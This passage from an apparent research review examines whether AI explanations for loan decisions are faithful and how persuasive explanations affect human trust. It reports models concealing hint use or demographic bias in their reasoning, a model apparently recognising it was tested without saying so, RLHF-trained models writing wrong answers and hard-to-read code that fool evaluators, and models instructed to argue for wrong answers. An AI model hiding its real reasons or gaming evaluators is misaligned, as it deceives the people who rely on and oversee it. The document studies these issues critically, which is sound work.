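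Young's rates were higher but ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also depended on how the traces were judged. One method used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. The other used a keyword search, then a panel of three models for the traces in which the search found nothing.

| Share of traces that acknowledged the hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel |
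|---|---|---|
| All hints and models | 69.7% | 82.6% |
| A professor's supposed opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A supposedly stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, all hints | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all hints | 68.3% | 98.9% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the twelve models by one method and first by the other. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor as an acknowledgement, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor but then argues for the answer on other grounds could therefore pass the keyword search and fail Claude's check. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was also almost twice what Chen and colleagues had reported, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judge and changes to the model may explain the difference.

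A further comparison based only on keywords found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a customer who sees only the answer would rarely learn about the hint.

Some models rarely mention hints, even in their reasoning. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested two families of openly available models with the sentence "I think the answer is X." In 109 chains of reasoning, a model gave in to this suggestion on a knowledge question. A keyword search for mentions of the suggestion flagged two of these chains, but neither actually referred to it.

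Hint tests also have limits. A model may change its answer for an unrelated reason and land on the hinted one by chance, in which case the test counts a faithful trace as unfaithful. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not. Hint tests detect only omissions, so a trace could acknowledge the professor, add four invented reasons and still pass.

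### Influences that nobody planted

For a bank, facts already in its files matter more than artificial hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers and decide on 2,500 synthetic applications. Another model read a few applications and proposed facts that might sway the decision. For each fact, the researchers made two versions of an application that differed on that fact, for example in one sentence about the applicant's religion. They counted how often the decision changed in each direction and checked whether the reasoning cited the fact.

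Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 more approvals in 2,500. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as less important than the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Either argument could convince a reviewer who saw only that one. Five of the seven models also favoured women, usually without stating it, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone.

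These models are now old, and the edited applications may have differed in more than the intended fact. But the method did well on a check where the answer was known. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply a particular bias and hide it, their procedure found 85% of the hidden biases. It wrongly flagged none of the biases that the model stated openly.

A more favourable picture comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve and fall for fewer hints, and propose measuring how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score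 is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 75% of the time without the explanation and 81% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.25 = 0.24. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations that other, sometimes stronger, models wrote for the same answers. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

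Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models were mainly obscuring social bias. When models predicted people's incomes, for instance, their explanations were misleading more often about education and occupation than about sex or race. This is compatible with the loan results, because a bias that changes four decisions in a hundred hardly affects how well anyone can predict the rest. An explanation could therefore omit the bias and still score well, even though those four decisions may matter most to a lender.

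### Accurate predictions from the wrong reasons

An explanation can even predict a system's decisions almost perfectly while hiding what drives them. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which facts a system should use to advise judges on bail. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to include prior jail time and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a system that did the opposite, using readable rules, so they knew exactly how it worked.

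They also wrote three explanations as simpler rules, all of which agreed with the system on nearly every defendant. In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the system's real rules or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Agreement with the system | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
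| Explanation with race, gender, jail and court record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and court record only | 98.2% | 88% |

The misleading explanations worked because other facts in the file correlate with race and gender and can stand in for them. In the extreme case where everyone in one postcode belonged to one ethnic group and nobody elsewhere did, a rule about postcodes and a rule about ethnicity would agree on every applicant. Both rules would then agree perfectly with the model's output, and Herman defines a good descriptive explanation by that agreement.

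With about ten people per group, the 9.1% is probably one person, so the reported 9.8-fold increase in trust is very imprecise, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. Participants had also read a warning that the explanations described only correlations, which evidently did not protect them. Being able to ask questions may have helped. When six other students could request explanations broken down by race or gender, only one trusted the system.

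Mayne and colleagues' tests have a similar weakness. They use similar cases from real data, which avoids absurd combinations of facts but keeps many of the correlations between them. An explanation could therefore score well by citing a fact that only correlates with the real cause. Changing one fact at a time, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, exposes these errors better, though it can miss effects that depend on several facts together.

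### No answer key

Lakkaraju and Bastani could prove that their explanations misled people because they had written the rules themselves. Nobody has a true explanation of a large neural network to compare others with. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, researchers asked language models to rank which inputs had mattered in credit models, and the rankings generally matched the reference explanations poorly. A mismatch shows that the language models were wrong when the reference is a simple regression, but SHAP is itself an explanation method and may also mislead.

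Without an answer key, researchers can't easily tell which test to believe when tests disagree. *Lie to Me* cites earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data. Developers have trained models to write more faithful reasoning, but usually by targeting one measure, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that gains on one measure may not carry over to others. A supplier that reports a single faithfulness score should therefore say which test produced it and what that test would miss.

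Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs, instead of asking whether it is faithful. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. For the bank, a sensible standard might be that changing any one or two facts the explanation omits almost never reverses the recommendation. An explanation could meet that standard and still reveal little about how the network calculates its estimate.

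Reading the network's internal workings directly does not yet solve the problem. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them down into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has moved towards work that could improve AI safety within about 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, and the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

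Written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Translating a model's internal activity into words can recover some of its unwritten reasoning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe the numbers inside another, and a third model to reconstruct those numbers from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. However, the training only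 indirectly rewards true descriptions, because it scores how accurate the reconstruction is, so the researchers had to check their findings with other methods.

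## Why convincing explanations are taken for correct ones

Tests of faithfulness are slow and often give conflicting results, while a bank can count accepted recommendations every day. It might therefore try out many explanations and keep those that lead reviewers to accept the most advice. But fluent wording, length, an expert tone and agreement with the reader's existing beliefs all make an explanation more convincing without making the advice any more correct. If the bank selects explanations by acceptance, it will get more of whichever quality is easiest to produce. Reviewers often can't check the substance, so acceptance can rise while the advice gets no better.

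This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. Acceptance may be a fair sign of a good explanation, but it becomes a worse one once a team's job is to raise it.

### What selection by acceptance achieves

Suppose that an explanation's effect on acceptance is the sum of two parts. Soundness is the part that comes from how well the reasons support the advice, and style is everything else. If the two are independent and both follow bell curves, then for explanations chosen because they convince people,

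average gain in soundness = gain in acceptance × V(soundness) / (V(soundness) + V(style))

where V is the variance of each part. If soundness has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and style one of 6, the variances are 4 and 36, and the fraction is one tenth. An explanation that raises acceptance by 10 points more than the average one then owes about 1 point to soundness and 9 to style.

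On these assumptions, selection is wasteful but not harmful, because the chosen explanations are still slightly sounder than average. It does harm when soundness and style conflict. An explanation of Dana's refusal might be sounder if it added that her debts have fallen for a year, but reviewers would probably accept the refusal less often, so a team that selected by acceptance would leave that out. The difference in effort has a similar effect, since a team can rewrite every explanation in a confident tone in an afternoon but may need years to gather better evidence about who defaults.

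### Empty reasons and the feeling of understanding

A reason can persuade people even if it contains no information. In an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), someone asked to go ahead of people using a university photocopier, giving either no reason, a real reason (being in a rush) or an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

| Reason given | Agreed, 5 pages | Agreed, 20 pages |
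|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for a larger favour it had no effect. People apparently listened more carefully when the favour was larger. The groups were small, and Folkes (1985) only partly replicated the result. In that replication, people were less willing to help if the reason was something the person asking could have controlled, so they must have paid some attention to it.

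Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that empty explanations in software that recommends food led to about as much trust as real ones. However, they had only 30 participants in three groups, so they could easily have missed a difference.

Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation more appealing. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) showed people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with an irrelevant statement about the brain. The statement made the explanations, especially the bad ones, more satisfying to laypeople and neuroscience students, but not to neuroscience experts. It also made the explanations longer, which might have caused the effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) later separated the two and found that length and neuroscience each made explanations more satisfying. Michael and colleagues (2013) ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found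 that pictures of brain scans did little or nothing to make scientific arguments more credible, contrary to earlier claims.

People are poor judges of whether they have understood something. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write out how the devices work, people rated their understanding lower. They overestimated their understanding of film plots and procedures much less, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the result. Chromik and colleagues (2021) found a similar illusion among people without technical training who saw SHAP attributions for individual predictions. They thought they understood the whole model, but rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested them.

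Some philosophers, such as Trout (2002), go further and argue that the sense of understanding is a bad guide to truth, because hindsight and overconfidence can produce it without any knowledge. Nguyen (2021) explains that nobody can investigate everything, so people use a feeling of clarity as a signal to stop thinking about a question. Anyone who can create that feeling can get them to stop too early. At the bank, an explanation that created this feeling would also shorten decision times, and so look efficient.

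In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher of science Peter Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation, which the evidence supports best, from the loveliest, which would give the most understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive power" is likely but gives little understanding, while many conspiracy theories would explain a lot if they were true but are unlikely. Lipton still thought that an explanation's loveliness is often a useful guide to how likely it is.

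Lipton and Trout may each be right about different situations. Scientists who prefer theories that unify many facts have seen such theories succeed and fail in experiments, so they have had a chance to learn when the preference misleads them. A bank reviewer who prefers well-written refusals has had much less chance to learn when that preference is misleading, and the writer may have chosen the words for their effect.

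### What people infer from a language model's explanation

Language models make it very easy to add length and confidence to an explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and then estimate the probability that its answer was right. They also recorded the probability that the model assigned to the answer, which participants didn't see.

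They measured how well each set of probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The three models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but those given by people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about their errors that the explanations did not convey.

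In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. People were more confident in an answer after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident when they saw only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". But long explanations raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and people told the two apart no better with them (0.54) than with the single sentence (0.57).

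Wording also had a strong effect, which could be useful. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's own probability, people were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But the people's own answers were no more accurate, probably because they knew too little to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations against source links. Each of their 308 participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI system that answered half of them correctly. The last two columns below follow from the published acceptance rates.

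| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 | 51.5% |

Discernment is negative in the first row because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but more for right ones, so they did not make discernment worse. Sources alone did better on both discernment and accuracy.

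Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. When responses had no sources, the average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for explanations of right answers and 5.51 for explanations of wrong ones. A company that used this rating to choose between explanations would not be favoring correct answers.

The sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the system was wrong, people who clicked still got most questions wrong, but they answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who saw links but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no links. People chose for themselves whether to click, so the more careful ones may have clicked more.

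Some participants noticed contradictions. In three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, the facts conflicted with the conclusion. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it listed, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Because only three explanations were contradictory, the questions might account for some of the difference. If the difference is real, a model that writes more coherently would mislead people more often when it is wrong.

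Other researchers have tested explanations written to support false claims. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 1,192 people rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after seeing AI feedback, half of which was false. Some saw only a label, such as "This is TRUE", and others also saw reasons written by GPT-3, an early language model.

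False labels alone raised belief in false news headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and false reasons added another 0.32. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no less affected. But reasons that didn't logically support the label were less convincing for false headlines, so readers did not accept every reason they were given.

The study's title goes further and calls deceptive explanations more convincing than honest ones. The evidence is that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more. However, someone who already rates a true headline at 4.5 can move up by only half a point after an honest explanation and down by as much as 3.5 points after a deceptive one. If people tended to be right at first, deceptive explanations had more room to change their ratings. The researchers also had not planned this comparison in advance.

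They made a mistake in one of their trivia examples. They listed "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and classed as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange so that it is easier to find after a crash, but flight recorders are orange. The results above come from the headlines, so this error doesn't affect them.

In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), more than 200 people reported nearly the same trust in misleading explanations of wrong answers as in ordinary explanations of right ones. A bank that surveyed its reviewers about their trust in AI explanations might therefore not notice if the explanations had become misleading.

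### Training models on approval

Developers use people's approval to train language models as well as to evaluate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. If raters approve of some wrong answers because they sound right, training could make the model better at writing such answers without anyone intending it.

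In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. After training, approval rose by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points for the answers and 14.3 for the programs, but correctness hardly changed. In one version of the question task, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

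The programming task shows how this could happen. Before the main experiment, the researchers found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check each program. They therefore rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two easiest available tests. The model learned to write programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests, but were still partly wrong.

This evidence is now much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the three experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute the general point that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. But the size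 of the effect in ordinary training is unknown, and the original figures can't be used to estimate it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about selecting explanations for persuasiveness. An AI adviser that had read a story argued for one of two answers to a question about it. Half of the time, it argued for the correct answer. A judge who couldn't read the story had to choose between the two answers. To make the adviser more persuasive, the researchers had it write several versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. The judge became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive.

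If style and soundness were independent, selection would have made the chosen arguments slightly sounder, so independence cannot explain this result. The researchers suggest that the adviser already argued well for right answers, so selection mostly improved its arguments for wrong ones. The judges in this part of the study were language models, so people might respond differently.

### When the reader can check the argument

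All of this depends on readers being unable to tell a sound argument from an attractive one. When they can, persuasion is good evidence of truth. The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue that human reasoning evolved for arguing with others, and that people look less hard for faults in their own arguments than in other people's. On one well-known logic puzzle, only about one person in ten finds the solution alone, but most groups find it after discussion. A member who has the answer can usually show the others why it is right, in steps they can follow.

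An experiment suggests that knowledge of the topic matters in a similar way. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

In the first conversation, the student had felt very sure about the question. When the model disagreed, it persuaded the student 84% of the time if it argued for the right answer and 57% of the time if it argued for the wrong one. In the last conversation, the question was the kind the student had felt least sure about, and the model was not detectably more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. In the first of the experiments, it persuaded slightly more people of wrong answers (82%) than of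 right ones (76%). People most often ask for advice when they are unsure, which is also when being persuaded is the weakest evidence that the advice is right.

Even people with relevant knowledge can make mistakes when checking an explanation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a conversation with a language model as a series of checks, and bases its guarantees on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If, for example, the first happens 20% of the time and the second 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. If the same persuasive wording misleads the person every time, the checks aren't independent and repeating them helps much less.

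Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested whether people check claims better with evidence than with an explanation. They gave 80 people claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw an explanation from ChatGPT, which judged 78% of the claims correctly. Others saw Wikipedia passages, or two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

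| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations on both sides | 73% | 56% |

The one-sided explanation and the passages led to almost the same overall accuracy (74% and 73%), but people needed 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 with the passages. A company that looked only at average accuracy and speed would choose the explanation and miss that, on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, people did worse with it than with no help. Showing people both the explanation and the passages took slightly longer than showing the passages alone and did not fully undo this harm.

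Two-sided explanations reduced overreliance, but people also lost some of the benefit of right explanations. From these figures, one can work out when they are worth using. If ChatGPT is right with probability p, the two kinds lead to equal accuracy when

87p + 35(1 − p) = 73p + 56(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.6. Two-sided explanations would lead to more correct judgements only if the system were right less than 60% of the time, assuming that people behaved the same way at other levels of accuracy. This fits the results of Palod and colleagues, whose two-sided explanations looked safest when half of the answers were wrong.

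Two-sided explanations may have worked partly because ChatGPT was bad at arguing for false conclusions. In about 27% of their accounts of how they decided, participants mentioned that both explanations had ended up supporting the same answer. A newer model would probably argue for the wrong side more skilfully, and participants would lose that clue.

### When opponents argue both sides

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Debate is mainly compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. The experiments where more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate used consultancy. Khan and colleagues found the opposite effect in debates, where selecting more persuasive debaters on both sides made the judge more accurate.

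This is the best counterexample to the Goodhart argument, and the earlier division into soundness and style suggests why it works. If both debaters are equally skilled, style helps each about equally, so the difference in soundness decides the debate. If one were much more skilled, style would help that debater more.

The researchers also tested human judges with the most persuasive models. Judges were right 60% of the time with only the question, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. In earlier work, people who could read the story themselves scored about 89%. Judges who could ask the debaters questions did no better than those who only read the debate.

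A tool gave these judges an important advantage by marking every quotation that really appeared in the story, and they knew to trust only those. The researchers note that without such a tool, the debater on the wrong side could invent a different story. A bank could do something similar by having one AI system argue for approving Dana and another for refusing her, with every figure checked against her file. But unlike the stories, Dana's file doesn't contain the answer, so both debaters could quote it accurately and leave the reviewer undecided.

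Later studies mostly find that debate helps human judges, though the gains are smaller. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, a topic on which many already had strong views. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. A consultant who agreed with a person's initial belief often strengthened it, whether or not it was true, and one who disagreed often met resistance.

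*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The judges in the debate group started about ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. When weaker language models judged, debate clearly improved accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others.

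Consultancy may also be an unfairly weak baseline for debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that these experiments often make the consultant defend an answer it would not have chosen. An ordinary AI system defends the answer it considers best, which is usually right on tasks it does well. It would be fairer to compare debate with a consultant that chooses its own answer. The same paper cites earlier work in which debate had a smaller advantage in mathematics, coding and logic, where judges did not depend on the debaters to reveal a hidden text.

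### When errors come to light later

Even someone who can't judge an argument might learn from experience that its source is unreliable. Jones and colleagues tested this by having the model argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In one experiment with 420 students, the model always used the fifth conversation to argue against a right answer that the student had been about 95% sure of. Some students had learned the correct answer after each conversation and others had not. For comparison, some students saw only the model's answer and had no conversation.

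| Students who gave up their right answer | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, told the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, not told | 38% | 48% |
| Statement only, told the correct answers | 25% | 6% |
| Statement only, not told | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much more sceptical of a model that had misled them. Those who didn't were persuaded by it about as often as by a model that had always been right (38% versus 48%, a difference that could be due to chance). Across all groups, conversations persuaded 42% of students and bare statements 17%. The arguments therefore raised the persuasion rate by 25 percentage points, all in favour of wrong answers.

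Feedback can also lead users to accept errors when a system has a good record. Students who had seen the model give four correct answers were the most likely to believe its fifth, which was wrong. Their trust was reasonable, but a system that is nearly always right could badly mislead its users when it is wrong.

Students were also bad at working out why a model had been wrong. In an earlier experiment with feedback, those who talked to the consistently wrong model rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the researchers had told the model to mislead students.

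These students learned the correct answer within moments, but the bank gets feedback years later and only on the loans it approves. The reviewer might therefore learn to distrust the system's arguments for approval but keep believing its arguments for refusal, even if both were equally unreliable.

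## Whether trust rises with better explanations

After adding explanations, the bank might survey its reviewers and find that their average trust in the system has risen from 4 to 5 out of 7. The increase would indicate good explanations only if trust depends on explanation quality. Trust might instead rise whenever people see any explanation, or whenever the system's advice has recently been right.

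### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude that matters when the outcome is uncertain and the user has something to lose. Trust is only one cause of reliance. A reviewer who distrusts the system may follow it anyway because 40 files are waiting, and another who trusts it may overrule it because she knows the applicant's trade well. Trustworthiness is the system's fitness for the task, which doesn't depend on how much either reviewer trusts it.

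People can trust a system too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See call such cases misuse. The opposite is disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Trust is calibrated if it matches what the system can do. Lee and See also consider the resolution of trust, which is how finely it distinguishes between levels of capability, and its functional specificity, which is whether it distinguishes between the system's separate functions. Suppose the bank's system is right for 90% of salaried applicants, who make up three quarters of the total, but only 50% of self-employed ones. The table shows how often a reviewer expects the system to be right.

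| | Salaried | Self-employed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's actual accuracy | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Reviewer's expectation without explanations | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Reviewer's expectation with explanations | 88% | 52% | 79% |

Without explanations, her average trust is exactly right, but she trusts the system too little on salaried applicants and far too much on self-employed ones. Explanations correct both errors almost entirely, but her average trust falls by a point, so a bank that surveyed only overall trust would conclude that the explanations had achieved nothing.

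Trust can also match a system's quality by luck. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a reviewer trusts a good system because its screens look professional, her trust is unwarranted, even though the system deserves it. She would trust the system just as much if it got worse.

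Researchers can test this by measuring trust, changing how good the system is, and measuring trust again. Suppose the bank tries a version that is 60% accurate instead of 80%. If trust falls only from 75 to 72 out of 100, most of that trust probably depends on something other than accuracy. The bank would have to run the test with and without explanations to find out what they contribute, because reviewers may notice the extra errors on their own.

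### Questionnaires and behaviour

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it by questionnaire. The most popular questionnaire, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has seven statements that express trust, such as "the system is dependable", and five that express distrust. It was written for automation in general. More than half of the publications reword their questionnaires for AI, and few check that the new version still works.

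Scharowski and colleagues ran such a check with 1,485 people, who watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car behaving well or badly. Average trust was 4.57 out of 7 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, with a similar gap for the car. The questionnaire can therefore detect a large difference in how well a system behaves. An explanation would probably make a much smaller difference, which the questionnaire might miss.

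The viewers also risked nothing. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust exists only where the user accepts a risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. By that standard, many experiments with laypeople measure something more like a general impression of the system.

Many researchers reverse the distrust items and average all twelve into one score. Scharowski and colleagues advise against this. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70 in their data, compared with about −0.95 in Jian and colleagues' data, and a two-factor model fitted the answers better than a one-factor model. A reviewer who answers 4 to every statement gets a combined score of 4. So does one who averages 5 on the trust items and 5.4 on the distrust items, perhaps because she finds the system excellent for some applicants and dangerous for others. The combined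 score hides the second reviewer's doubts, which the bank should want to know about.

Researchers disagree about whether behaviour measures trust better than questionnaires do. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues that people demonstrate trust when they choose to rely on a system, whereas a questionnaire records only how they perceive their own trust. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) considers behaviour a poor measure of an attitude, and points out that researchers have used the weight of advice to measure trust when it measures reliance. The reviewer with 40 files waiting might rely on a system without trusting it, which is a good reason to distinguish the two. But a bank would have little use for reported trust unrelated to what its reviewers do, so it should measure both trust and reliance.

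Measures of people's reported trust and of their behaviour often give different results. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, notes several studies in which the two disagreed.

### Adding any explanation

In some experiments, people trusted a system more when it gave any explanation. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), participants worked on optimisation tasks with an algorithm, and their total trust scores rose whether the explanation was given as rules, a picture or text. In *I think you need help! Here's why* (2024), a system read people's facial expressions and offered hints. People who also saw explanations scored 1.29 standard deviations higher on a trust scale, a very large effect, and accepted more of the hints.

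In the optimisation study, explanations also raised scores for familiarity and for propensity to trust, which is meant to be a person's general willingness to trust automation. An explanation of one algorithm should hardly change that willingness, so some of the increase may come from growing used to the task or from a generally better mood.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pools 90 studies selected from 1,305 search results covering 2017 to 2024. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.204 if every study is assumed to estimate the same true value, and 0.196 if the true value can vary between studies.

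Explainability and trust share about 4% of their variation (the square of their correlation). If both follow bell curves, someone above the median for explainability has about a 56% chance of being above the median for trust, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The studies' results also differ a great deal, and 78% of that variation goes beyond sampling error (I² = 78%). Based on the published variance between studies, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.38, so in some settings explainability may have almost no connection with trust.

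The paper reports some results inconsistently. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in the abstract but weak in the analysis, and their scale classes 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. They give the second correlation as 0.196 in a table and 0.194 in the text, and the top of its 95% confidence interval as 0.218 in one place and 0.210 in another. The Z-value, which compares the correlation with its margin of error, is 17.126 in the table and 7.68 in the text. An interval from 0.174 to 0.218 implies a Z-value of about 17, so 7.68 is probably the mistake. The average correlation is small whichever figures are right.

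The correlation is harder to interpret. Atf and Lewis did not measure the quality of explanations, so their result doesn't show that better explanations increase trust. They also classify 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, which don't normally produce a correlation. And if the same people rate both explainability and trust, those who like a system may rate it highly on both.

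This last problem also affects research on doctors. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found ten studies of how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, three found no effect, and two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation. The largest of the five, a survey of 295 doctors in Taiwan, found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it, but already liking the AI might have led them to give both answers.

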